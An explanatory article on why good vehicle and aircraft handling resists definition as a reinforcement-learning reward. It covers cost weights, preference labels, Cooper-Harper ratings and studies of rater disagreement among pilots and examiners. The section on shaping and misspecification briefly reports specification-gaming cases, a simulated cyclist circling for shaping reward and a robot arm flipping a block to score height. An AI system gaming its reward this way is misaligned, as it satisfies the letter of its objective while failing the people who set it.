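# Why good handling is hard to define in safety-critical control, and why hand-written rewards for it are brittle

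## Rewards, trade-offs and preferences: the basic ideas

Handling is the way a pilot, a driver or an automatic controller takes a vehicle through a whole manoeuvre, including how promptly the vehicle responds and how steadily it holds its line. People who fly, drive or build vehicles can usually recognise good handling, but few can write down a formula for it. Engineers now need such a formula because they train controllers for aircraft, drones and cars by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out actions (mostly in a simulator), receives a number after each one and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. The formula produces those numbers, so if it leaves out part of what good handling means, the program can score well and still handle the vehicle badly.

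*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) starts from the claim that no unambiguous model of good handling exists. Experts may agree that chasing another jet requires a trade-off between quick response and smooth flight, but still have vague and differing ideas of what those two properties are and how much each should count.

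### Policies, returns and costs

A policy is the rule by which a controller chooses an action in each situation. For an aircraft the situation, or state, might consist of height, speed and attitude, and the action might be a stick or throttle command. Running the policy once from start to finish produces a trajectory, which is the record of states and actions over one flight, drive or attempt. A reward function gives each step of the trajectory a number, and the return is the sum of those numbers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

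G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where τ is the trajectory, R the reward function, and each s and a a state and an action. Wind or traffic makes one run differ from the next, so the score of a policy is its expected return, the average over the trajectories it tends to produce.

Control engineers have long done the same thing with the sign reversed, writing a cost and looking for the controller that minimises it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) connects the two fields through the standard textbook case, in which the cost at each step adds a penalty for distance from the target to a penalty for the size of the control action. In one dimension, this cost is q × s² + r × a², where s is the distance from the target, a is the control action, and the designer chooses q and r. A larger r makes the commands gentler but lets the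 vehicle wander further from the target. Negating this cost gives a reward function. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy minimises the cost exactly when it maximises the negated cost, provided the total is a linear function of the step costs, such as a plain sum or an average. This follows because multiplying every total by −1 turns the smallest into the largest.

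Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor, a number below 1 applied again at every step, partly so that an endless sum stays finite. Discounting can change which policy is best, as an example from Georgiev and colleagues shows. A robot stands at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. The penalty for each step is one more than the number of the position it starts from, so walking to the goal brings a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 brings a penalty of 1 per step for ever. Without discounting, the robot should walk. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty is 10 for staying put for ever and about 11.4 for walking, so the best policy is to stay at 0.

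### Two controllers and one weight

Suppose an engineer is comparing two controllers that keep an aircraft on a set path. Tracking error is the average distance from the path. Roughness, for now, is the average change in the command from one step to the next. Controller A stays close to the path and works the controls hard, with an error of 4 and a roughness of 6. Controller B drifts more and moves less: its error is 7 and its roughness 2. Neither wins on both counts, so the engineer needs a rate of exchange between them. The usual device is a weighted sum,

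cost = error + w × roughness

in which the weight w is the amount of extra error worth accepting to get rid of one unit of roughness. A costs 4 + 6w and B costs 7 + 2w. The two are equal at w = 0.75, where both cost 8.5. Below that A wins (7 against 8 at w = 0.5), and above it B wins (9 against 10 at w = 1).

The engineer can't tell from the two flights whether the weight should be above or below 0.75. Someone tuning a racing drone might pick 0.3 and someone tuning an air ambulance might pick 2, and neither would be wrong. The weight is also meaningless without its units. If the engineer halves the unit of roughness, the roughness scores double to 12 and 4 and the crossing point falls to 0.375, though the flights haven't changed.

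This example keeps w at 1, where B wins, and changes only the definition of roughness. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a passenger feels it as a lurch. The command sets the acceleration directly, so the size of each jerk equals the size of the change in command. Each flight has ten steps at which the command can change. Controller A changes it by 6 every time, while controller B holds it still nine times and changes it by 20 once. The average jerks are still 6 for A and 2 for B, but the largest are 6 for A and 20 for B.

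| Roughness means | A | B | Cost of A at w = 1 | Cost of B at w = 1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change of command | 6 | 2 | 10 | 9 | B |
| Largest jerk | 6 | 20 | 10 | 27 | A |

Adjusting the weight to allow for maxima being larger than averages does not put B back ahead, because 4 + 6w is smaller than 7 + 20w for every weight w of zero or more. Both definitions are also reasonable. *Before the Body Moves* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, reports mean jerk as a sign of overall smoothness and peak jerk as a sign of the largest abrupt change.

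### What experts can disagree about

Two people who measure error and roughness in the same way but use different values of w disagree only about weights. This is the easiest kind of disagreement to handle, because a single number expresses it and simple arithmetic finds the point where their verdicts begin to differ.

Researchers disagree even on how to define smoothness. In *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015), who study patients recovering from strokes, found at least eight measures in use and little consensus on how to measure it. They define smoothness as a movement's freedom from stops and starts, regardless of its size and duration. Several popular measures, including root-mean-square jerk, don't meet that definition. They add that smoothness depends on the task, because a hand that has to pass through a set point on its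 way to the target may have to slow down there, however skilled the person is. The task would seem to matter in the same way when comparing a tight turn with a gentle one.

The choice of measure can change how motions rank. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) scored three synthetic robot-arm motions: a short smooth one, the same motion at half speed, and the short one with a deliberate correction before the grasp. Spectral arc length, which measures fine variation in the speed trace, ranked the slow copy last. A measure of how far the motion strays from a smoothed copy of itself ranked the slow copy first and the corrected motion last. Mean jerk also ranked the corrected motion last but gave the other two nearly equal scores. Path length gave those two the same score because they follow the same route.

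Real recordings did not support one natural definition either. Bassi used 200 demonstrations by better and worse human operators to test how often each measure ranked a better operator's recording above a worse one's. Spectral arc length did so in about 95 per cent of pairs, but the recording's duration alone did so in 96 per cent. Among recordings of similar length, spectral arc length fell to 63 per cent, while mean jerk rose to 90 per cent, from 58 on the full set. That last comparison rests on 40 recordings, only seven of them by worse operators, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the same reversal appeared on a second task. Balasubramanian and colleagues had already revised spectral arc length in 2015 because the original score changed when the same movement took longer. Mean jerk has a similar fault, since slowing a movement down lowers it. The measure that tracked skill best in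 Bassi's matched recordings is therefore closely related to measures that the stroke researchers reject as invalid.

Driving research has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) scores comfort both by weighted acceleration, following an international standard, and by jerk. It presents its own method as the most comfortable overall, although two alternatives did better on one of the jerk scores (1.714 and 2.229 against 2.483). A passenger who cared most about that kind of jerk would prefer one of those alternatives.

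People can also disagree about which properties to include. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car, and someone has to decide which of these go into the sum. Leaving a property out gives it a weight of zero, usually without anyone having argued for that weight. If a formula rewards progress but leaves out the passenger's experience, it does not penalize violent acceleration, so a policy trained on it may well accelerate violently.

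These disagreements can overlap. Knox and colleagues are sure that passenger experience belongs in a driving reward, but they call the concept underdefined. They describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The car was never in danger, but for a moment the passenger could not tell whether the driver had seen the obstacle. Measures of jerk may not capture that uncertainty. Someone who says "comfort is missing" may therefore mean a property that nobody has yet defined or weighted.

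### Soft qualities and hard limits

Smoothness is a soft quality. More of it is better, but a pilot will give some up for a tighter track. A minimum altitude is a strict limit, and a flight that goes below it has failed however smooth it was. A weighted sum has no natural place for such a limit. The usual workaround is a large penalty, which Bewley and colleagues use for minimum altitude in one of their jet tasks. But other gains can still outweigh a penalty. If the formula subtracts 100 for each step below the minimum, a flight that dips below it for one step and thereby reduces its tracking-error penalty by 120 scores 20 points higher. A larger penalty makes such trade-offs rarer. An infinite penalty would rule them out, but it would also give a slight breach and a crash the same score, which leaves a learning program with little information to improve from while most of its attempts still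 break the limit.

Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, make the same point about comfort penalties in simulated driving and restrict the actions instead. Every tenth of a second, their program calculates which combinations of acceleration and steering rate keep the car within set bounds on acceleration and jerk, and the policy can choose only from those. Violations stayed below 1 per cent. It would be simpler to cut excessive commands back to the limit, but this spoils fine control, because the permitted range of steering is so narrow at speed that many different commands end up as the same one.

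Their bounds, though, come from published profiles of normal and aggressive driving rather than from physical limits, and a car can exceed even the aggressive profile without losing its grip. Such manoeuvres are forbidden because essentially no human driver would choose them and no passenger would accept them. A hard limit in the software can therefore still depend on somebody's judgement of what people will tolerate.

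### Shaping and misspecification

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward function that help the program learn how to do the task, beyond those that measure whether it was done well. In the formal version, which Bahrpeyma (2026) sets out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the program trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping term, but is finally judged on R alone. In a standard cautionary example from 1998, a simulated cyclist that earned extra reward for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

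*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies a form of hint that leaves the best policy unchanged. Each state s is given a number Φ(s), its potential, and the hint for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1, the hints around a loop that ends where it began add up to zero, because the gains and losses in potential cancel. The paper also shows that any other addition to the reward may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the task. Many writers use the term "reward shaping" more loosely for any alteration to a reward, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out.

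The formal version assumes that somebody can say which part is R, but with handling that is often unclear. A term for keeping the wings level might be a hint about how to fly an approach or part of what a good approach is, and two pilots could disagree about which it is.

Reward misspecification is the broader problem of a formula that, taken literally, rewards something other than what its designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The two aircraft controllers give a less obvious example. If the passengers hated lurches but the engineer's formula used the average change of command, then at w = 1 it would select B, even though B has the single lurch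 of 20.

Engineers commonly respond by watching what the program learns, adjusting the formula and trying again, which is called trial-and-error reward design. Georgiev and colleagues would prefer that engineers express costs in physical quantities such as time, energy or money, instead of adjusting them until the behaviour looks right. That advice is easy to follow for fuel, but handling has no such unit.

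### Preference labels

A pilot who cannot name a value for w may still be able to watch two flights and say which was better. That answer is a preference label. Twenty recorded flights make 190 possible pairs, and an expert need label only some of them. To get from labels to a reward function, one needs an assumption about how a person's answers relate to the returns of the two trajectories. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bewley and colleagues write in this form:

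P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp((G(A) − G(B)) / β))

G(A) and G(B) are the two returns according to the person's own unstated reward function, and β sets how often the person chooses wrongly. Suppose an expert uses a weight of 1 and defines roughness as average change of command. Return is negative cost, so A has a return of −10 and B a return of −9. With β = 1, the chance that this expert picks B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If B's return were 3 higher than A's, the chance would be about 0.95. The chance of picking the trajectory with the higher return approaches 1 as β approaches zero, and 0.5 as β grows.

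The formula depends only on the difference between the returns. Adding 50 to both returns does not change its result, and neither does multiplying both returns and β by ten, so labels alone cannot determine the zero point or the scale of the hidden reward.

To fit a reward model, the program uses the formula to search for the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. Suppose an expert sees A and B ten times, mixed in among other pairs, and picks B seven times. Each choice of B has a probability of 0.73 at w = 1 and 0.27 at w = 0.5, where A's reward is higher by 1. The ten answers together are about 55 times as probable under the higher weight, provided that the expert judges roughness the same way the formula measures it.

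## How test pilots and flight examiners rate handling, and how far they disagree

Experts were scoring handling long before engineers trained controllers by reinforcement learning. Test pilots rate how easily and precisely a pilot can make an aircraft do its job. Flight examiners rate the pilot, usually by watching that person fly. A skilled pilot can fly a poor aircraft well, so agreement on one kind of rating does not imply agreement on the other. Both kinds of expert normally mark a single aircraft or flight instead of choosing the better of two.

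### The Cooper-Harper scale

*The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) set out the scale that test pilots use to rate an aircraft's handling. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) still called it the internationally accepted standard. Cooper and Harper define handling qualities as the characteristics of an aircraft that govern how easily and precisely a pilot can perform the tasks its role requires. They include displays, weather and the pilot's stress among the influences on a rating, because a test pilot cannot easily separate these from how the aircraft responds to the stick.

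Measuring how accurately an aircraft flies can't replace pilots' opinions of its handling, because pilots adapt. A good pilot works harder in a sluggish aircraft and holds much the same line, so the recorded tracking error can be nearly identical for a pleasant aircraft and an exhausting one. But the exhausting one leaves the pilot less attention for navigation, the radio or an emergency. Cooper and Harper knew of experiments in which physical effort, measured for instance by adding up control movements, matched pilots' ratings well, but that works only if mental effort hardly varies between the aircraft. Their term "workload" covers both kinds of effort, and they saw no way at the time to measure all of it except by asking the pilot.

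The test pilot flies a set task, such as an approach and landing, and then answers up to three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the aircraft is controllable while the pilot does the job. If a fighter stays in the air only when its pilot drops every other duty to control it, the answer is no and the rating is 10. If the aircraft is controllable, the pilot next decides whether adequate performance is attainable with a tolerable workload. If it isn't, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. If it is, the last question is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. "No" leads to 4, 5 or 6, and "yes" to 1, 2 or 3. The pilot then picks one of the three numbers by its description.

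| Rating | The aircraft | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Reaches desired performance without compensating for the aircraft |
| 2 | Good, with negligible faults | The same |
| 3 | Fair, with some mildly unpleasant faults | Compensates minimally to reach desired performance |
| 4 | Minor but annoying faults | Compensates moderately to reach desired performance |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable faults | Compensates considerably to reach adequate performance |
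| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable faults | Compensates extensively to reach adequate performance |
| 7 | Major faults | Cannot reach adequate performance at any tolerable workload, but keeps control without difficulty |
| 8 | Major faults | Compensates considerably just to keep control |
| 9 | Major faults | Compensates intensely just to keep control |
| 10 | Major faults | Loses control during some part of the task |

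Performance in this table means precision of control. The people running the test decide beforehand what counts as adequate, and often set a stricter standard for what counts as desired. For a landing, they might use the vertical speed at touchdown and the distance from the intended spot. With invented figures, landing within 50 metres of the spot might be desired and within 150 metres adequate. Compensation is the effort and attention the pilot puts into making up for the aircraft's faults, beyond what the task itself demands.

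An instrument can check whether a landing fell within 50 metres, but it cannot determine the rest of the rating. Ratings of 3 and 4 both mean that the pilot achieved desired performance. A 3 means that this took minimal compensation and the aircraft is good enough as it is, while a 4 means that it took moderate compensation and the aircraft should be improved.

Cooper and Harper considered defining each rating by a specific level of performance and workload. They gave up because pilots trade one against the other, so any such set of definitions would contradict itself. They concluded that this tradeoff is too complex to define explicitly for all tasks. An engineer writing a reward function has to put a number on the same kind of tradeoff. The Cooper-Harper scale avoids the problem by letting pilots weigh performance against workload themselves and report only the resulting rating.

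They also warned against adding faults together. If a test pilot rates an aircraft's pitching and rolling behaviour separately, the sum of the two ratings does not describe the whole aircraft, because controlling both at once creates work that neither test includes. When a pilot gives one rating for several tasks that are equally likely and equally long, the rating tends to reflect the worst of them. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a very good landing can offset a poor approach.

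### Why the ratings are ordinal

The ten ratings are ordinal, so they rank aircraft without measuring how much their handling differs. The step from 3 to 4 has not been shown to be as large as the step from 5 to 6. Showing this would require an independent measure of handling quality to compare the ratings with, and Cooper and Harper point out that none existed. They compare the problem to temperature and comfort, because comfort does not rise evenly with temperature even if a thermometer rises evenly as heat is added.

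Averaging the ratings can therefore mislead. Suppose two pilots rate one aircraft 2 and 6, and both rate another aircraft 4, so that each aircraft averages 4. The first aircraft's pilots disagree about whether it needs any improvement, while the second's agree that it has a minor problem that should be fixed. Cooper and Harper expected engineers to average the ratings anyway, and accepted that this sometimes gives some insight. They wanted the pilots' spoken comments recorded too, since engineers can learn what to change only from the comments.

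The scale is also absolute, meaning the pilot judges each aircraft against the needs of the task, not against the aircraft flown before it. Cooper and Harper thought the effort of each evaluation would help the pilot forget the previous one. But they noticed that pilots still make one comparison, hesitating to call any aircraft excellent in case the next one is better than they had thought possible.

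### How much test pilots' ratings vary

If a rating depends on a pilot's private sense of effort, it should vary between pilots and even between two flights by the same pilot. Scroggs, Dronfield and Smith (2023), in *Inter- and Intra- Pilot Rating Variability during Dynamic Interface Simulations*, had pilots repeatedly land a simulated rotorcraft on various ships. Some runs repeated earlier wind conditions, and many others changed the wind only slightly. After every landing, the pilot gave a Cooper-Harper rating and a rating on a five-point effort scale designed for deck landings. Most of the standard deviations, which measure how far ratings spread around their average, were between 0.2 and 0.8.

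That sounds small on a scale of ten. But the pilots very rarely used 1, 7, 8, 9 or 10, which leaves five ratings in regular use, and Scroggs and colleagues call the spread high for that reason. The ratings 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, for example, have a standard deviation of about 0.75. Two of those six say that the aircraft is satisfactory as it is, and four ask for improvement. (A standard deviation also treats the steps between ratings as equal, which is the liberty that Cooper and Harper warned about, so it is better to look at which side of a boundary the ratings fall.)

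Some of this scatter may come from the small changes in wind rather than from pilots changing their minds. Scroggs and colleagues recommend repeating each condition enough times to be confident in the result. Repetition makes the average rating more stable, but it cannot help much when pilots consistently disagree about how much effort is too much, because the average then depends on which pilots took part.

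People can also apply different standards while using the same words. Cooper and Harper describe an airline pilot who rated some configurations 5 and 6 in a test of landing approaches, which on the scale means faulty but tolerable for the purpose. Afterwards the pilot said the airline would not accept any aircraft rated worse than 4½. Cooper and Harper thought the pilot had rated as a pilot and then spoken as a manager. The pilot had two thresholds for the same approach, so a researcher who recorded only "acceptable" or "not acceptable" could have got either answer, depending on how the question was put.

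### From ratings to formulas

Military buyers cannot base a contract on a test pilot's impressions, so the US services wrote numerical requirements for flying qualities. MIL-F-8785 and its successor, MIL-STD-1797, sort aircraft into three levels, which correspond roughly to Cooper-Harper ratings of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. To find the limits for each level, engineers used flights and simulations in which they had deliberately varied an aircraft's response. They plotted each variant by its measured properties, labelled it with the pilots' ratings and drew boundaries around the regions that pilots had liked.

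One of these properties is the control anticipation parameter. When a pilot pulls the stick back, the nose first accelerates upwards, then the aircraft settles into a steady pull that presses the pilot into the seat. The parameter is the initial pitch acceleration divided by the steady change in g-force. For the most demanding kinds of flying, such as air combat, the Level 1 band in MIL-F-8785C runs from 0.28 to 3.6 radians per second squared per g. An aircraft feels sluggish below the band and abrupt above it, so a reward term that kept increasing with quicker response would push a controller above the band.

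The limits summarise what pilots said, although they look like results from physics. Cooper and Harper wanted ratings used in this way, as a standard against which engineers could develop theories and check measurements. They also recognised that no single-property limit will fit every aircraft, because researchers usually derive a limit for one property while keeping all the others at satisfactory values, and real aircraft seldom meet that condition. An aircraft that only just meets several limits at once may handle worse than engineers would expect from any one of those limits. This is one reason test pilots still fly aircraft that meet the specification on paper.

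A crash in 1992 shows why an aircraft's response matters. On 25 April the test pilot Tom Morgenfeld was flying the YF-22, a prototype of the F-22 fighter, low over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. He lit the afterburners and raised the landing gear to climb away. The nose began to swing up and down, and within seconds the aircraft hit the runway with its wheels up, slid for well over a kilometre and caught fire. Morgenfeld survived.

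Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, although the fault usually lies in how pilot and aircraft combine. The YF-22's tail surfaces could turn only so fast. When the commands required a faster rate, the surfaces lagged behind the stick and the aircraft responded late to each correction. A pilot who sees the nose still rising pushes the stick harder. By the time the push takes effect, the nose is already coming down, so the pilot has to pull, and that correction takes effect late as well. A pilot at a few thousand metres can let go of the stick and wait, but Morgenfeld was too low to do that, at about twelve metres.

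Such a fault may never show up in gentle flying, because the surfaces keep up as long as the commands stay small. Scoring a controller or a test programme on average smoothness over calm flights could therefore miss it. Bailey and colleagues advise designers to be wary of control systems that perform excellently only when the aircraft behaves just as the model predicts, since their performance can deteriorate very quickly once a disturbance arrives. They also tell project teams to deliberately look for handling problems, and report that managers resist this advice more than any other on their list because it looks like a search for reasons to fail.

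### Rating the pilot

Unlike test pilots, airline examiners mark people, on forms that cover communication and judgement as well as flying. A poor mark can send a pilot back for retraining or end a career. Mavin, Roth and Dekker (2012), in *Should we turn all Airline Pilots into Examiners?*, showed 92 airline pilots three films of crews in a simulator, chosen as examples of poor, average and good performance. Each pilot worked alone, using a standard form to mark six measures from 1 to 5. The marks varied greatly among the flight examiners, as well as among the captains and the first officers.

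To find out why, the researchers brought in 18 more pilots, six from each of those ranks, and had them mark films in pairs while talking through their reasons. In *Good reasons for high variability (low inter-rater reliability) in performance assessment*, Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014) analyse how the nine pairs assessed one captain. In the film, the crew breaks off a landing because they cannot see the runway. Fuel is limited, the weather is marginal and there is a headwind on the way to the alternate airport. The captain would like to try again, but the first officer wants to divert, and after discussing it they divert.

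All the pilots worked for the same airline, had practised with the same form and could replay the film as often as they liked. Under the airline's rules, a pilot who gets a single 1 or three 2s must repeat the assessment. Two of the nine pairs failed the captain, and two more gave two 2s, one short of a fail. Marks for knowledge of facts and procedures, which one might expect to be the most objective item on the form, ranged from 1 to 5.

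The pairs disagreed partly because they noticed different things. Only one pair noticed that the captain had asked the control tower for a different flight level from the one the first officer had requested. They also interpreted the same events differently. Four pairs thought the crew discussed diverting too late, one thought they did so too early, and two thought both, since the crew should have settled the matter before the approach and not raised it again during the climb. Another pair found the timing appropriate. All three pairs of captains heard the captain pressure the first officer, but two of the three pairs of first officers heard no pressure, even though first officers might be expected to be the most sensitive to it.

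Even pairs that agreed on the facts could judge them differently. Seven of the nine found that the captain clearly knew the fuel rules, but some thought a plan that stretched those rules showed mastery of them, while others thought the captain was fudging them. *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?*, a study of three pairs of airline captains who assessed two films, likewise reports that some assessors gave different marks for the same or similar reasons. This resembles a disagreement about how much weight to give each reason, although none of the assessors had written down any weights.

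Roth and colleagues argue that such variation is not random error. They built a mathematical model that gives each observation a weight and a degree of approval between 0 and 1, then predicts the mark. It reproduced the marks that eight of the nine pairs gave for knowledge. However, the researchers chose the weights and translated each pair's stated reasons into numbers, which weakens the support for their argument. The model shows that the marks are consistent with the reasons, but it can't show whose reasons were better.

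These pilots argued mostly over decisions and conversation. Only one of the six categories, keeping the aircraft within tolerances, is handling in the narrow sense. Smith, Niemczyk and McCurry come closer to studying handling in *Improving Scoring Consistency of Flight Performance through Inter-Rater Reliability Analyses*. They filmed ten student flights of a standard instrument pattern on a computer-based trainer, and four instructors gave each flight a single mark from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

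| Flight | Instructor 1 | Instructor 2 | Instructor 3 | Instructor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| J | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

All four raters failed flights D and I, but they disagreed about flight J, which they rated marginal, good, very good and excellent.

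Researchers often sum up such a table with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreements − agreements expected by chance) / (number of cases − agreements expected by chance)

Instructors 1 and 2 gave the same mark to six flights out of ten. Given how often each used each mark, chance alone would produce two matches, so their kappa is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa over the six pairs of instructors was 0.38. Smith and colleagues had hoped for at least 0.70.

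Kappa is a strict measure of agreement for scores like these, because it counts a 3 against a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Instructors 1 and 3 have a kappa of exactly zero, yet of the 34 pairs in which each instructor gave the two flights different scores, they rated the same flight higher in 24. Much of their disagreement is about how severely to mark, and it would disappear if they were asked only which flight was better. They would still disagree on the other ten pairs. For example, instructor 1 rated flight J above flights F and H, while instructor 3 rated it below both.

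### Does training remove the disagreement?

An engineer could reasonably reply that these disagreements show only bad preparation. Cooper and Harper say that large disagreements between test pilots usually result from incomplete test planning. Examiners might likewise agree if they had proper training and exact instructions on what to look for.

Training can help graders agree. In *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation*, Xie had 29 flight instructors at Purdue University grade scripted films of student pilots in a simulator for a small jet. Some of the instructors attended a workshop on how to observe behaviour, what each graded dimension means and what performance at each grade looks like. Afterwards they agreed significantly more, both with one another and with the reference grades. Because the experiment had a control group, this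 is good evidence that the workshop worked. However, statistical significance means only that the improvement was unlikely to be luck, and the instructors may still have disagreed a lot after the training.

Two other projects give an idea of how far raters disagree. Beaudin-Seiler and Seiler (2015), in *A Study of How Flight Instructors Assess Flight Maneuvers and Give Grades*, tested instructors at Western Michigan University on films of stalls, steep turns and slow flight, then held practice sessions and tested them again with the same films about a year later. Cairns (2021), in *Gold Standards Training and Evaluator Calibration of Pilot School Check Instructors*, trained ten check instructors, who conduct final flight tests, at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida.

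| Raters | What kappa compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaudin-Seiler and Seiler: up to 1 year's experience | Instructor with reference grade | 0.197 | 0.339 |
| Beaudin-Seiler and Seiler: 13 months to 2 years | Instructor with reference grade | 0.325 | 0.270 |
| Beaudin-Seiler and Seiler: more than 2 years | Instructor with reference grade | 0.357 | 0.344 |
| Cairns: all ten check instructors | Instructors with one another | 0.202 | 0.198 |
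| Cairns: leaving out one unusual instructor | Instructors with one another | 0.187 | 0.235 |

The jump among Western Michigan's novices is between two largely different groups of people. In the year between the tests, most of the original novices moved up into the next group, and the newcomers who replaced them had taken a special course on joining. If we follow the same people instead, the first-year instructors went from 0.197 to 0.270 and the group above them from 0.325 to 0.344. There was no untrained comparison group, so some of that small gain may come from a year's experience. The university's full-time flight faculty, who oversee the quality of instruction, had scored only 0.340 on the first test.

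Kappa was low in Cairns's study partly because nearly every reference grade was a 4 out of 5. When almost all the marks are the same, chance agreement is so high that kappa stays low whatever the raters do. The check instructors did much better in percentage terms, matching the reference grade about 77 per cent of the time both before and after the training discussion. But percentage agreement can overstate how well instructors grade, and a training programme judged by it alone could count an instructor who had stopped distinguishing between flights as its greatest success. After the discussion, one instructor gave all 33 tasks a 4 and so agreed with the reference 94 per cent of the time, the highest in the group. Another responded by giving 5s for the first time, and that person's agreement fell from 79 to 45 per cent.

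*Reliability of CRM Evaluations* lists an agreement index of 0.85 for overall technical marks during rater training at a regional airline. The index compares the spread of marks with the spread that random marking would produce. On a five-point scale, 0.85 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.55, so most raters would be within a mark of each other. This suggests that experts who train together can give similar marks for technical flying, though one might still pass a pilot whom another would fail. Roth and colleagues cite a three-year calibration effort that improved agreement only moderately.

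Instructors also lack a routine check on their marking. One speaker at an industry conference, quoted in Halldale's *EATS Data*, called them "lonely riders" who get feedback only from their students, most of whom say everything was fine.

### Does a tighter definition remove it?

Western Michigan's films also test how instructors grade against precise standards, because the later lessons in the course applied the US aviation authority's published tolerances, such as staying within 100 feet of the chosen altitude. With these numerical limits, instructors could evidently agree on steep turns. In one lesson the reference grade was a 3, the level the lesson required, and between 92 and 100 per cent of the instructors in each experience group gave it. They don't seem to have just written down the required grade, a habit that Beaudin-Seiler and Seiler call "pencil-whipping", because in another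 lesson with the same requirement the steep turns deserved only a 2, and between 75 and 95 per cent of each group correctly marked them down.

The instructors did far worse at grading flying that was better than the tolerance required. The films included several manoeuvres with a reference grade of 4, the highest, and on the first test hardly any instructors awarded it. For slow flight and both kinds of stall in one early lesson, no instructor in any of the three groups did. Even after the practice sessions, no group reached 25 per cent on any of these items. One instructor explained, "I don't give 4's". An instructor can use a tolerance of 100 feet to judge whether a turn is good enough, but not to distinguish an acceptable turn from a beautiful one. An engineer who wants a controller to fly well, rather than just stay within the limits, needs the top of the scale, where these instructors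 agreed least.

Another way to tighten the definition is to break the performance into small pieces and record only whether each one happened. Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues tried this with 28 evaluators at a major airline in *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*. The evaluators watched a 25-minute film of a crew dealing with an engine failure on take-off, an abandoned approach and a second attempt to land. On a form, they marked whether the crew had performed each of 29 actions.

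On average, the evaluators agreed with the reference answers on 79.6 per cent of the items, with individual scores between 52 and 97 per cent. The average correlation between two evaluators' answers was only 0.38. All 28 evaluators gave the reference answer on whether the crew had flown the precision approach properly on one engine, but just 36 per cent did on whether the crew had followed the procedure for abandoning an approach on one engine. The evaluators credited the crew with 32 per cent of the actions it had not performed and overlooked 17 per cent of those it had. Years of experience, rank and familiarity with the scenario made no appreciable difference.

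Goldsmith and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to problems with a new form. The change from a four-point scale to a two-point one confused some evaluators, and a few items had ambiguous wording that could be rewritten. Among the items that the crew had performed, leaving out the three worst raised agreement from 83 to 89 per cent. Better wording would therefore remove some of the disagreement.

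The evaluators also gave each part of the flight an overall mark from 1 to 4, and for two of the three parts these marks covered the whole range. For those two parts, the overall marks matched quite well with marks the researchers calculated from each evaluator's own ticks, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.76. Goldsmith and colleagues take this as a sign that the evaluators were consistent and really disagreed about how good the flying was.

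The same pattern would appear, though, if evaluators formed an overall impression first and then filled in the boxes to match. One pair of flight examiners in Roth and colleagues' study said they started from a gut feeling and then looked for descriptions on the form that confirmed it. If this is common, examiners are using the ticks to justify a judgement they have already made, and an engineer who built a reward function from those ticks would be fitting weights to justifications rather than to the factors that produced the judgement.

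## Three hand-written rewards for flying a fast jet

Bewley and colleagues set out to build software that could show trainee pilots how to handle a fast jet well and score the trainees' own flights. Both uses need a standard of good handling, but their central thesis is that no unambiguous standard exists. In a chase, for example, one expert might call a response quick if the jet closes the gap early, while another might call it quick if the jet reacts promptly to every turn.

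Bewley and colleagues explain this by saying that much of a pilot's knowledge is tacit, meaning that the pilot can't spell it out. They concede that pilots can surely put some of it into words, but they treat all of it as tacit to find out how much a program can learn under that restriction.

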